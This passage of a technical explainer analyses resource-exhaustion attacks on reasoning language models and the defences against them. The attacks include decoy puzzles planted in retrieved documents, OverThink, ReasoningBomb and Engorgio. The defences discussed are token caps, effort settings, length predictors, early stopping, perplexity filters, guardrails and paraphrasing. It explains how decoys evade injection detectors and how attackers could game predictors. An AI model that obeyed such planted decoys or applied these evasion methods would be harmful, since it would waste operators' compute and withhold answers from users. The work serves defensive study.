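| 8,192 | 6.3% | 26.3% | 43.0% | 8.69 to 5.73 | 34.1% |
| 16,384 | 11.0% | 39.5% | 57.2% | 7.89 to 4.36 | 44.7% |
| 32,768 | 20.7% | 48.3% | 64.3% | 8.52 to 4.28 | 49.8% |

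A short formula explains most of the table. Let f be the fraction of requests that are malicious, a the average time the server spends on a malicious request, and b the average time it spends on an honest one. For every 100 requests, the malicious ones take 100 × f × a seconds and the honest ones take 100 × (1 − f) × b. The attackers' share of the computing time is therefore

share = f·a / (f·a + (1 − f)·b)

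Only the ratio a/b matters, which is how long a malicious request takes relative to an honest one. The results at 10% imply a ratio of about 3.4 at the 4K cap, 6.8 at 8K, 12.0 at 16K and 16.2 at 32K.

These ratios can predict the other columns. With 5% malicious requests, the formula gives shares of 15.2%, 26.3%, 38.8% and 46.0%, close to the reported figures. With 1%, it gives 3.3%, 6.4%, 10.8% and 14.1%. The first three are again close, but the reported share at the 32K cap is 20.7%. One per cent of 100 requests is a single puzzle, so an unusually long run could account for the difference. This variation would not have shown at the lower caps, which stopped nearly all the puzzles at the same length.

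Doubling the cap from 4K to 8K tokens doubled the time per malicious request, so almost every puzzle must have been hitting the limit. Doubling it from 16K to 32K increased the time by only about a third, because the model finished many of the puzzles before reaching the higher limit.

The throughput figures are less reliable. On a server that is always busy and handles one request at a time, honest throughput should fall by the attackers' share of computing time. The two figures nearly match at the 4K cap, but at 32K the attackers took 64.3% of the time and throughput fell by only 49.8%. The reported numbers imply that honest requests at 32K averaged about 7.0 seconds without attacks and 5.0 seconds with 10% malicious requests. The mix of honest questions, or the time the model happened to spend on them, evidently changed between runs.

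Lowering the cap from 32K to 4K reduced the attackers' share from 64% to 27%, still nearly three times their 10% share of requests. To regain 64% at the lower cap, they would have to send about 35% of all requests. This makes the attack easier to deal with, because rate limits can catch a sudden rise in requests.

The simulation is much simpler than a production server, which usually processes many requests together, so that long runs compete with others for memory as well as time. It also uses only ten puzzles, and its honest users ask short factual questions, which makes low caps look almost harmless. If they had submitted competition mathematics instead, a 4K cap would probably have brought the attackers' share down close to 10%, but only because it would have cut off many honest requests at the same length.

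### When the cap removes the answer

A cap limits the bill for an attacked request, but it may leave the user without an answer. Aziz and Kibria ran OverThink on three open reasoning models, apparently with a cap of 8,192 tokens. The users' questions came from SQuAD and normally took the models about 350 tokens. The researchers also tested ExtendAttack, which disguises the user's question.

| Model | OverThink runs with no usable answer | ExtendAttack runs with no usable answer |
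|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 86% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 44% |

Both attacks increased output about twentyfold, and the cap stopped them from going further, but the result for the user was an outage. Gu and colleagues note more generally that when a system reaches a cap, users get a truncated response instead of a delayed one. They recommend reporting how often this happens alongside any savings.

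A lower cap makes this kind of harm easier to cause. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, o1 used about 7,440 reasoning tokens on attacked SQuAD questions and still answered all of them correctly. A 4,000-token cap would have ended most of those runs during the decoy task, saving the customer nearly half the reasoning tokens but losing the answers. When someone else's planted text causes the long reasoning, the operator has to decide whether wasting 7,000 tokens is worse than losing an answer. For a customer-support tool that handles one question at a time, losing the answer is usually worse.

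In direct abuse, a missing answer hardly matters because the attacker didn't want one. Liu and colleagues' 128-token puzzles drew an average of 32,530 tokens from Nemotron, of which 32,506 were reasoning and 24 were left for the answer. The operator could have stopped these runs much earlier without hurting an honest user.

Budget forcing should suit indirect abuse better than an outright stop, since the model can still try to answer, though only after a trace spent mostly on a Sudoku puzzle. It may still manage a simple question about a passage in the prompt, but its answer to a question that needs several steps would probably be worse. Aziz and Kibria didn't test this, and the experiments in *s1* used ordinary problems without decoys.

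### What honest users lose

Liu and colleagues argue that low caps are often impractical because they cut off legitimate reasoning, and that providers frequently set caps of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens for this reason. Their measurements support the first claim. They gave five open reasoning models the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and the average output ranged from 12,662 to 23,191 tokens.

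These averages are enough to calculate a minimum for the share of runs that a lower cap would cut off. If a fraction p of the runs are longer than the cap, those runs can be at most 32,768 tokens long and the rest can be at most as long as the cap. The average therefore can't exceed p × 32,768 + (1 − p) × cap, which gives

p ≥ (average − cap) / (32,768 − cap)

| Model | Average output on AIME problems | Minimum share cut off at 4,096 | At 8,192 | At 16,384 |
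|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 12,662 | 30% | 18% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17,104 | 45% | 36% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 17,760 | 48% | 39% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18,136 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23,191 | 67% | 61% | 42% |

The true shares are almost certainly higher, because the minimum assumes that every run is either exactly as long as the cap or exactly 32,768 tokens long. Not every lost run would have been correct, and Liu and colleagues don't report accuracy, so the number of correct answers a cap would remove can't be estimated from their data.

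The right cap varies widely between models. GPT-5, at its medium effort setting, averaged 2,222 tokens on the same kind of problem, though the researchers tested it on only a few. A 4,000-token cap would be tolerable for GPT-5 on these problems but would cut off at least two-thirds of Nemotron's runs. Even on SimpleQA's short factual questions, Nemotron averaged 4,464 tokens, more than the lowest cap in the queue simulation.

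The number of tokens a model uses on the same prompt can also vary widely between runs. Liu and colleagues sent each prompt three times and recorded half the difference between the longest and shortest run. For MiniMax-M2 on SimpleBench, this averaged 8,769 tokens, so the longest run exceeded the shortest by about 17,500 tokens on average. Under a cap, a user who asks the same question twice could get a full answer the first time and a truncated run the second.

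A cap based on one kind of task can cut off legitimate answers to another, such as programming. Aziz and Kibria tested a length threshold set at the 99th percentile of normal output on short reading-comprehension questions. They used it to flag long outputs after they were generated, but a cap at the same length would have stopped every OverThink attack. It would also have cut off 69% of the same model's legitimate answers to HumanEval, a set of programming problems, though none of its answers to GSM8K's primary-school mathematics problems and none of its news summaries.

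### Where shorter reasoning does no harm

Accuracy generally rises with the amount of reasoning, then levels off at a point that depends on the task. For models that still accept a reasoning budget, Anthropic suggests starting near the minimum of 1,024 tokens for simple tasks and at 16,000 or more for complex ones, and warns of diminishing returns from larger budgets. Anthropic noted in older documentation that Claude often leaves part of the budget unused, especially above 32,000 tokens.

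On hard mathematics, extra reasoning can still help after the model would normally have stopped. Muennighoff and colleagues used budget forcing to lengthen the reasoning of their 32-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 50% to 57%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the model solved about two more. This suggests that accuracy had not quite levelled off as reasoning grew longer, but it is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

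Reasoning can be shortened more on easier problems. Gu and colleagues cite CoT-Valve, a training method that reduced average reasoning on GSM8K from 741 tokens to 225 while accuracy fell by less than 0.2%. They also cite work in which an instruction to reason concisely shortened responses by about 48% with negligible loss of accuracy, except on mathematics.

*Plan and Budget* (2025) reports a similar result for a single token budget applied to the whole problem. On problems with right or wrong answers, the budget cut the average output of a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 28%, from 2,105 tokens to 1,526. Accuracy stayed at about 90%, judging by the paper's efficiency score, which is accuracy squared divided by tokens. The same calculation for QwQ-32B, another open model, suggests that accuracy rose from about 85% to 91% while output fell by 27%. For OpenAI's o4-mini,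 output fell by 11% and accuracy by about one percentage point.

The savings were smaller on tasks that the paper scored by word overlap with a reference answer. The three open models used 11% to 16% fewer tokens, with scores almost unchanged. o4-mini, whose output was already the shortest, used slightly more tokens with the budget (355) than without it (347), so the budget was evidently a request to the model rather than a hard limit.

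These results come from models that had learned or been prompted to reason more briefly, so they don't show that hard caps do little harm. A model that would normally use 741 tokens will usually be partway through the problem if it is stopped at 225 without warning, even if it can reach an answer in 225 tokens when it reasons briefly from the start. An operator who wants a low cap therefore does better to shorten the reasoning first, through an effort setting or a budget fitted to the request, and then set the hard limit well above the resulting length.

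Developers then need to recheck the cap whenever they change the model. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to using Claude through its Bedrock service, says that a request that doesn't mention reasoning runs without it on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with it on Claude Sonnet 5. The reasoning tokens count towards both the bill and `max_tokens`, so a limit that had left enough room for the answers alone could start to cut them off, even with no attacker and no change to the application's code except the model's name.

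## Can the token budget be fitted to each request?

A single cap for all traffic must accommodate the longest legitimate job, so a question about opening hours gets the same allowance as a competition problem. A fitted budget would give the opening-hours question a few hundred tokens and the competition problem twenty thousand. The developer, the model or some other software then has to judge how much reasoning each request needs, and an attacker can try to get a larger budget by sending an input that looks difficult.

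### Effort settings

The simplest way for a developer to fit the budget is to send an effort level with each request. OpenAI lists seven levels, from "none" to "max", though each model supports only some of them. Claude models have up to five, from "low" to "max". Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers, calls effort "soft guidance" that doesn't guarantee a token count. At "low", Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, and at "max" it always reasons, with no constraint on depth.

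Kumar and colleagues tested whether a lower reasoning-effort setting protects a model from their decoy attack. They ran OpenAI's o1 at its three effort levels, with and without a general-purpose decoy in the retrieved text.

| Effort | Normal reasoning tokens | Under attack | Increase | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 350 | 4,940 | 14.3× | 4,590 |
| Medium | 750 | 7,310 | 9.7× | 6,560 |
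| High | 810 | 10,180 | 12.6× | 9,370 |

Moving from high to low effort halved the cost of an attacked request but didn't remove the amplification. An attacked request at low effort still used six times as many reasoning tokens as a normal one at high effort. Moving from medium to low cut reasoning tokens by more than half for normal requests but by only about a third for attacked ones, so the ratio between them rose even though attacked requests cost less.

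This result is for o1, an old model from 2024. Effort scales have more settings now. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts five or six for each size of GPT-5.6. Kumar and colleagues compare newer models, up to Claude Fable 5, but by generation rather than effort level, so their comparison can't show whether today's low settings hold up better.

Changing the effort level during a conversation can also cost money. Providers cache the part of a prompt they have already processed and charge less when the next request reuses it. On Claude, the effort level is part of the processed prompt, so a new level invalidates the cache. In Anthropic's example, switching from high to medium effort forced the service to write 3,546 tokens to the cache again. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains how developers can avoid this on its newer models by adding an item to the conversation that changes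 the effort and leaves the cached text intact.

Anthropic recommends keeping one level per conversation and using instructions in the prompt to adjust reasoning on individual messages. Asking Claude to think hard makes it more likely to reason on that turn, and asking for a direct answer makes it less likely. This is convenient for developers, but it means text in the prompt can affect how much the model reasons. The guide covers instructions from developers and users, and Claude may give less weight to the same request in a retrieved web page. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files, and urges developers to audit the files their model can read.

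### Models that choose their own length

Current models also adjust how much they reason within the level the developer sets. OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones at every effort level. Claude may reason or skip reasoning entirely, depending on the complexity of each request. Several recent Claude models, including Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, offer only this mode, and AWS notes that developers can't turn reasoning off.

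Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SelfBudgeter*, show one way to train a model to make this judgement. Their models write down a token budget first and then try to solve the problem within it. Training had three steps:

1. The researchers ran the original model on mathematics problems and recorded whether it was right and how many tokens it used.
2. They fine-tuned it on 3,630 correct solutions, with each solution's real length filled in as the budget, so that the model learned the format.
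3. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training software rewards its better attempts.

A correct answer always earned more than a wrong one. The model lost points if its budget exceeded the length of the original model's correct solution. It also lost points if the solution missed the budget by more than a tolerance α, that is, if

|length − budget| / budget > α

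The tolerance shrank from 6 to 0.1 over the course of training, so the model had to match its budget more and more closely.

| Model size and test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 2,865 | 1,232 | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 5,327 | 2,327 | 74.9% | 78.5% |
| 1.5 billion, AIME 2025 | 14,444 | 4,288 | 22.2% | 21.1% |
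| 7 billion, GSM8K | 1,918 | 991 | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 5,387 | 2,667 | 86.7% | 86.9% |
| 7 billion, AIME 2025 | 22,159 | 12,242 | 28.9% | 30.0% |

Responses became 61% shorter on average for the smaller model and 48% shorter for the larger one. The budget accounts for only part of this reduction, because the smaller model's GSM8K responses also shrank, to 1,258 tokens, when Li and colleagues rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. The budget made the most difference on the hard AIME problems, where this simpler training left responses at 11,095 tokens.

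The shorter style did little harm to honest users. On GSM8K, the smaller model got 20 questions wrong that it had answered correctly in its longer style, but it also got 173 right that it had answered incorrectly before.

The model's token budgets rose steadily with difficulty, from GSM8K through the five levels of MATH to AIME. Customers want this, but it also means that a puzzle resembling a competition problem gets a competition-sized budget. The benchmark figures give a rough idea of how much such a disguise could inflate token use. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model used 11.6 times as many tokens on AIME as on GSM8K. Training roughly halved its token use, but the ratio was still 12.4 afterwards. For the smaller model, the ratio fell from 5.0 to 3.5.

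Unsolvable problems may be worse. When the original model had answered a training problem wrongly, Li and colleagues couldn't tell how many tokens a correct answer needed, so the reward included no penalty for the budget in those cases. The model therefore had no direct incentive to budget modestly for problems beyond its ability, and a question with contradictory premises closely resembles such a problem. This is a prediction from the training rule, because they tested the model on standard benchmarks, not on inputs designed to waste tokens.

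A written budget gives the server an estimate of the response's length before most of the computation is done. The server could then refuse the request, ask the user to confirm it, or set a hard cap a little above the budget. In the variant that kept to its budgets best, about 98% of GSM8K responses and 96% of MATH responses came within 50% of the budget, so a cap at 1.5 times the budget would have cut off at most about 2% and 4% of them. But that variant solved only 63% of the MATH problems. Another variant solved 74% of the MATH problems but stayed within 50% of its budget on only 71% of GSM8K problems and 78% of MATH problems.

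### Predicting length before generation

An operator can also add a separate predictor of response length without changing the model. Liu and colleagues built one for the attacker's side while training their puzzle-writing model, because full responses took longer to generate as the puzzles improved.

As the target model reads the prompt, it produces a long list of numbers at each token, called the hidden state. A small neural network takes the hidden state at the prompt's last token and estimates the logarithm of the reasoning length. Using the logarithm keeps a few enormous lengths from dominating the training. The server has to process the prompt anyway, so the estimate adds very little computation. Liu and colleagues report about 0.2 milliseconds per estimate, while full responses to seven increasingly strong puzzles took between 23 and 191 seconds each.

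The network was trained on a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its estimates of response length had a correlation of about 0.75 with the real lengths on the training data, and 0.56 both on held-out puzzles and on lengths from a different model, Qwen3-32B. A correlation of 0.56 means the estimates accounted for about 31% of the variation in length. Given two held-out puzzles, the network picked the one with the longer response 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That was enough to train an attacker and may be enough to order requests in a queue, but it is too weak for setting a tight limit on any one request.

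These correlations also exclude every run that reached the 16,384-token limit, which are the ones a defender most needs to predict. In the main experiment, Qwen3-32B generated an average of 24,024 tokens on the finished puzzles, so a typical successful attack was longer than any run in the predictor's test.

Leaving out truncated runs makes statistical sense because they don't show where the model would have stopped. But an operator rarely needs the exact length, only whether a request will pass some threshold. A run that hit a 16,384-token limit passed every lower threshold, so a predictor trained to answer yes or no could learn from it. The reported correlations don't show how accurate such a predictor would be.

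The test also contained only puzzles written by a language model. The correlation could well be higher on mixed traffic, because a puzzle is easier to distinguish from a question about a date than from another puzzle. Distinguishing puzzles from legitimate competition mathematics would still be hard, because both draw long responses.

ReasoningBomb's training rewarded puzzles that a network predicted would produce long outputs, so a defender using the same network should be able to flag them. An attacker who knew about the predictor could instead search for puzzles that have a low predicted length but produce long outputs. Anyone can do this on an open model, because they can compute the same hidden states as the defender.

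### Why the same prompt can run short or long

No predictor can be exact, because the same prompt doesn't always produce a response of the same length. The serving software picks each token partly at random, and an early choice can make the rest of the response longer. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Robust Length Prediction* by running each prompt 16 times on two older models without a reasoning stage, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B.

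For a typical prompt, runs differed from the prompt's median length by 12% to 18% on average, depending on the model and the type of task. Occasionally a run was far longer, and in six example prompts the longest run was two to four times the median. Such a distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than the ordinary spread would suggest.

Most earlier length predictors were trained on one run per prompt, which may have been unusually long. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on repeated runs, using either the median or the whole spread of lengths. The better version missed the median by 57 tokens on average for Qwen and 44 for Llama, compared with 64 and 49 for the best earlier method.

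The median minimises the average absolute error, so it is a good estimate of typical length, but it is a bad cap because about half of all runs exceed it. If the spread in the six examples carried over to a request with a predicted median of 4,000 tokens, the operator would need a cap of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens to avoid cutting off the longest of 16 runs. A predictor trained on the full distribution of lengths could estimate a high percentile directly, though 16 runs provide little evidence of how long a prompt's one-in-a-hundred run would be.

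Output length can vary even more in reasoning models. When Liu and colleagues ran SimpleQA questions three times each on Nemotron 3 Nano, the longest run exceeded the shortest by about 7,700 tokens on average, so a budget fitted to the typical run would have cut off the answers to many harmless questions.

### Stopping when the answer stops changing

The server can also decide when to stop the reasoning while it is under way. At regular intervals it copies the run, closes the reasoning in the copy with the marker used in budget forcing, and has the model write a short trial answer. If several trial answers in a row agree, the server ends the main run and returns that answer. A 20-token trial every 500 tokens adds about 4% to the tokens generated, and the trials can reuse the main run's KV cache.

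Two solutions that Li and colleagues print in full show the benefit and the risk of stopping a model early once its answers agree. In the problem, two aquariums hold the same number of fish, but one has 4 snails and the other has 32. The difference in snails is twice the total number of fish. The original model correctly worked out that each tank holds 7 fish, then reread the question and arrived at 7 several more times. Early stopping would have saved much of that repetition. The budget-trained model answered 14, then checked and confirmed it, so a stopping rule based on agreement would have accepted the mistake.

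The method's value against abuse should depend on the kind of input. What follows is reasoning from how it works, not a test result.

- With a decoy, the trial answer concerns the user's own question. If that question is easy, the trial answers could settle while the model was still busy with the decoy.
- A prefix that makes the model doubt itself might fail for a similar reason on an easy problem, since each new attempt would tend to reach the same answer.
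- Contradictory premises could keep the trial answers changing until the run reached its cap.
- A puzzle that is really hard has no stable answer until late in the run, so there is little to save.

An attacker who knew about the rule would try to keep the answers changing. Kumar and colleagues point to a precedent in early-exit networks, older models that skip their remaining layers once an intermediate result looks good enough. Researchers found inputs that made these networks slower and less accurate.

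Early stopping also needs answers that software can compare. Software can easily match two trial answers of "7", but two drafts of a program may differ on every line and still do the same thing. As with budget forcing, only whoever runs the model can use the method.

### Budgets set from the user's question alone

If the software that sets the token budget reads the whole input, it also reads any text a third party has planted there. Kumar and colleagues warn that retrieved text could lead such a system to choose a higher effort level. They suggest estimating the effort from trusted input instead, such as the user's question.

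In an application that reads web pages, a small model or a set of rules would choose a budget from the question before the application added any retrieved text. The main model would then read both the question and the retrieved text but work within that budget. A decoy in a web page couldn't raise the budget because it would never reach the estimator.

Kumar and colleagues propose this without testing it, and their results for o1 suggest that an effort setting would be too weak to enforce the budget. Even if the estimator had correctly chosen low effort for every question, attacked requests would still have averaged 4,940 reasoning tokens, so the budget has to be a hard limit. For o1's SQuAD questions, a limit of 1,000 reasoning tokens would have cut reasoning under attack by 87% and still allowed a normal question six times as many tokens as it usually needs. The application would also need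 budget forcing or a similar method to get an answer when the model reached the limit while still working on the decoy.

None of this helps against direct abuse. The attacker writes the question, so the supposedly trusted input is the attack.

The estimator also fails when a document really makes the task harder. The questions in Kumar and colleagues' datasets are all short, averaging about 12 tokens in SQuAD and FreshQA and 15 in MuSR. Yet o1 normally used 160 reasoning tokens on SQuAD, 570 on FreshQA and 1,300 on MuSR's murder mysteries. "Who is the murderer?" needs almost no reasoning if the document names the culprit, but a good deal if the clues are scattered over several pages. A request to fix a failing test is even less informative about how much reasoning is needed. The estimator has to either guess high, which lets a decoy use up more tokens, or guess low and cut off legitimate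 work.

Developers can often set better budgets by using what they know about their own product. A tool that looks up delivery dates and one that compares contracts need different budgets, and the developer can set each from past usage on documents known to be clean. If a request uses up its budget, the application can ask the user whether to continue. A planted document can still trigger that question, but the user decides, and has some idea of whether the task should need more work.

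## Can abusive requests be screened out before the model starts?

A screen checks each request before the model starts generating, and refuses suspicious requests or removes the suspicious part. Correctly refusing an abusive request prevents almost all the computation it would have caused. Screening doesn't require the reasoning trace, so developers who buy access to a closed model can use it too. But a screen can only examine the text of the request, and an abusive request may look ordinary until the model starts working on it.

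### Improbable text

The cheapest screen is a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. A small model reads the prompt and, at each position, assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. For a prompt of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p over all N tokens)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Random strings score higher than ordinary prose, so the filter flags any prompt that scores above a threshold. The check takes one pass over the prompt and generates no tokens.

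Screening requests in advance works best against attacks that an automated search has assembled token by token. Engorgio, for example, uses a model's internals to find strings that delay its end-of-output marker. These strings usually read as gibberish.

Because perplexity is an average, a long normal text can hide a short abnormal one. Suppose a document has a perplexity of 20 and an attacker replaces 3% of it with gibberish that has a perplexity of 5,000. The document's overall perplexity rises only to about 24. The operator can check the text in short windows instead, but each extra window is another chance to flag something harmless. A small model trained mainly on English prose can give high perplexity to log files, product codes and text in less common languages.

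### Harmful text and planted instructions

Many applications already screen text for other reasons. A content-safety classifier sorts text into categories of harm, such as violence or sexual content. A prompt-injection detector looks for text that tries to override the developer's instructions, including orders hidden in a document.

Aziz and Kibria tested a compressed version of Llama Guard 3-1B, a small content-safety classifier from Meta, on 50 prompts containing OverThink decoys and 50 clean ones. It flagged none of them. With only 50 attacks, the true detection rate could be as high as 7.1% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval), but even that rate would hardly help. The attack prompts contained a legitimate question and a logic puzzle, neither of which belongs in any category of harm.

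Kumar and colleagues tested their general-purpose decoy against an earlier version of Llama Guard and two commercial guardrails, Lakera and GA Guard. None of the three flagged it, so the attack worked as well as it did without them. This is more surprising for a product meant to detect injections, because the decoy is an instruction planted in someone else's document. Kumar and colleagues explain that the guardrails look for signs of a jailbreak, such as arbitrary strings or content that breaks a policy, and the decoy has neither.

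They expect a purpose-built detector to do better, because a puzzle in the middle of an encyclopedia article is out of place, but they didn't build one. Such a detector would also have to handle documents where puzzles belong, such as textbooks and exam papers.

### Asking a model whether a request is abusive

A more direct screen is to ask a language model whether the request is meant to cause excessive reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested this approach together with a perplexity filter, using Qwen3-32B as the model under attack. They ran three checks:

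1. A perplexity filter using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Its threshold was the highest perplexity of any SimpleQA question in the test.
2. An input judge. OpenAI's GPT-4o read the prompt and classified it as normal or malicious.
3. An output judge. GPT-4o read the first 2,000 tokens of the response and looked for circular reasoning, repetition or contradictions without progress.

The input screen flagged a prompt if either of the first two checks did, and the combined screen flagged a request if any of the three did. The table gives the share of each set that each screen flagged.

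| Requests | Average output tokens | Input screen | Output judge | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (honest) | 1,394 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (honest) | 12,662 | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Engorgio | 199 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| AutoDoS | 5,477 | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| OverThink | 2,556 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| CatAttack, which adds irrelevant text to a question | 5,034 | 2.7% | 0% | 2.7% |
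| Puzzles from an untrained model, without reasoning | 14,470 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Puzzles from an untrained model, with reasoning | 12,369 | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| ReasoningBomb, up to 512 tokens | 19,698 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The input screen caught every prompt from Engorgio and AutoDoS, but these attacks used relatively few tokens. Engorgio's prompts produced fewer tokens than SimpleQA's short factual questions, so the attack had already failed on this model. AutoDoS produced less than half as many tokens as the legitimate competition problems. All three sets of puzzles produced more than 12,000 tokens per request, and the combined screen caught less than 3% of each.

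Liu and colleagues report only a combined rate for the perplexity filter and the input judge, so their results don't show which check caught which prompts. They also rate AutoDoS's prompts as natural-looking, so the judge may have caught those, and the filter may have caught the gibberish from Engorgio.

The percentages for ReasoningBomb match whole numbers of flags out of 450, or 150 puzzles run three times each. If so, the input screen flagged one request and the output judge flagged six others. Blocking 1.6% of the puzzles in the server simulation described earlier would have reduced the attackers' share of computing time at the 32K cap from 64.3% to about 63.9%.

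The false positive rates may understate how often these screens would flag honest requests. The perplexity filter could not have flagged a SimpleQA question, because its threshold was set at the highest score of any question in SimpleQA. The other set of honest requests had only 30 problems, and a screen that wrongly flags one problem in ten could let all 30 through by chance. Neither set included program code, long documents or languages other than English.

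### Why a good puzzle gets through

A hard, coherent puzzle is also a legitimate request. The input judge's instructions listed puzzles, mathematics problems and complex reasoning tasks as normal, as any usable screen would have to. They described malicious prompts as containing gibberish, infinite loops, unsolvable constraints or hidden impossible requirements. ReasoningBomb's puzzles are fluent, so they don't fit the gibberish description. Some may well be unsolvable, but a judge often can't tell without doing much of the work the screen is supposed to prevent.

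Kumar and colleagues think a consistency check would easily catch questions with corrupted premises, though they report no test of one. Such a check should catch a blatant contradiction between two sentences, but it has the same problem when a contradiction appears only after several steps of algebra, because the checker would also need several steps to find it.

Liu and colleagues put the general point mathematically. A detector tries to distinguish abusive traffic from normal traffic, and the more the two differ, the fewer errors the best possible detector makes. Their measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical. It splits into two parts:

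total difference = difference between the prompts + average difference between the responses to a given prompt

An attack that keeps both parts small is hard to detect by any method. For a single model, the second part should be zero, because a given prompt produces the same range of responses whoever sends it. Reading the output can still help, but only by revealing something about the prompt that the input screen missed, such as how much work it requires.

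The first 2,000 tokens reveal little of that. They are about a tenth of the average ReasoningBomb response, and at that point the model is probably still making what looks like progress. An honest competition problem also runs well past 2,000 tokens. (Monitors that follow the whole trace as the model writes it have more to work with.)

The output judge may cost more than it saves. Stopping a response at 2,000 tokens saves about 17,700 tokens, but the judge detects only 1.3% of attacks, so the average saving is about 240 tokens per attack. At the Claude Opus 4.7 prices used earlier, that saving is worth about 0.6 cents, while having a judge at the same prices read the 2,000 tokens would cost 1 cent. The check would lose money even if every request were an attack, unless the judge was considerably cheaper than the main model.

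Nor does a flag say much about the person who sent the request. By Bayes' rule,

odds of abuse after a flag = odds before × detection rate / false positive rate

For ReasoningBomb against AIME problems, the ratio is 1.6/1.1, or about 1.4. If 1% of hard puzzles came from attackers, about 1.4% of the flagged puzzles would come from attackers. The ratio is very uncertain because the false positive rate appears to be based on a single flagged response, but nothing in the experiment suggests that a flag would justify suspending an account.

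An operator can at least recognise a puzzle it has seen before. When Liu and colleagues trained their attacker without a reward for variety, it wrote almost the same puzzle every time, with an average similarity of 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. With the reward, similarity fell to 0.54. They note that a server can reuse cached computation for a repeated prompt, but this saves only the work of reading a few hundred tokens, not of generating the thousands that follow. Refusing near-duplicates would save more, but only against attackers who reuse their prompts.

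### Cleaning retrieved text

With indirect abuse, the user's question is legitimate, so the operator doesn't have to refuse the request. The application can try to remove the planted text and answer as usual.

A relevance filter keeps only the parts of a document that bear on the question. The application can split the document into passages and keep the best matches, or ask a language model to pick out the relevant parts. Paraphrasing instead has a model rewrite the whole document, to preserve its meaning while changing the exact wording and structure that a decoy depends on.

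Kumar and colleagues tested both on MuSR's long stories, with GPT-4o as the filter. They used the general-purpose decoy and a tailored one written to blend into a particular document. The last column is a score for how closely the answers stuck to the user's question.

| Decoy and defence | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Answers on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy, no defence | 540 | 60% | 100% |
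| General-purpose, no defence | 3,710 | 100% | 100% |
| General-purpose, filtered | 3,030 | 0% | 0% |
| Tailored, filtered | 450 | 30% | 100% |
| General-purpose, paraphrased | 250 | 50% | 100% |
| Tailored, paraphrased | 820 | 40% | 100% |

The paper's text and table report these results differently. For the tailored decoy with filtering, accuracy is 40% in the text but 30% in the table. The text also describes the loss as roughly half, which fits 30% better. It first describes filtering as effective at removing decoys, but in the table the general-purpose decoy still produced more than five times the normal number of reasoning tokens after filtering, as a later passage notes. The paper's conclusion describes the defences as largely ineffective, but paraphrasing cut reasoning on the general-purpose decoy to less than half the normal level.

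The model scored 100% under an undefended attack, which is also strange because it scored only 60% with no attack. In the paper's main experiment, the decoy produced no such improvement on MuSR. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 10%, which suggests a very small test, perhaps ten questions, in which case the gap between 30% and 40% is one answer.

With those reservations, paraphrasing did better than filtering. It kept the answers on topic for both decoys and limited reasoning to at most 1.5 times the normal level. Filtering did worst on the general-purpose decoy, where it saved only 18% of the reasoning tokens and none of the answers related to the user's question. The filter had evidently kept the puzzle and removed the story. General-purpose decoys present the puzzle as necessary for answering the question, so a filter that selects relevant text may keep it.

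### Losing facts along with the decoy

Filtering failed in a different way against the tailored decoys. It brought the amount of reasoning back to normal, but accuracy was at best two-thirds of what it had been without an attack. Kumar and colleagues designed the decoys to cause this, by tying the planted text so closely to facts the answer needs that a filter tends to remove both. The attacker therefore wastes tokens if the text is left in, or spoils the answer if the filter removes both.

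A filter can remove facts the model needs even when nobody has planted anything in the text. In a murder mystery, the decisive clue may be a remark about the weather that contradicts someone's alibi. The remark looks irrelevant until the reader has worked out most of the solution. The filter has to judge relevance before the model has done that reasoning, so it is most likely to go wrong on the questions for which people use reasoning models. Filtering should be safer when a single sentence in the text states the answer.

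Kumar and colleagues report no results for filtering or paraphrasing clean documents, so it is still unclear how much either method harms honest users. Without those results, it is also impossible to tell how much of the lost accuracy came from the decoy and how much from the filtering or paraphrasing.

### What screening costs everyone else

Screening adds work to every request, including the great majority that are harmless. A perplexity filter adds little, but a judge adds a second model call that the user has to wait for. The operator can hide most of this delay by running the judge alongside the main model and cancelling the main run if the judge flags the request, though this wastes some tokens on flagged requests.

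Paraphrasing is much more expensive, because the model has to write out the whole document again. MuSR's stories average 895 tokens, and in this test the general-purpose decoy added about 3,200 reasoning tokens. If the rewriting model cost as much per token as the main one, paraphrasing every story would save money only if more than about 28% of them contained decoys. FreshQA uses long web articles, so the documents came to about 7,300 tokens, while the decoy added about 6,600 to o1's reasoning. At the same price per token, paraphrasing them would cost more than it saved even if every document contained a decoy. Paraphrasing costs less with a cheaper rewriting model, or with a fixed collection of documents that the operator can paraphrase once and reuse. A relevance filter usually writes less, but it has to run again for each new question.

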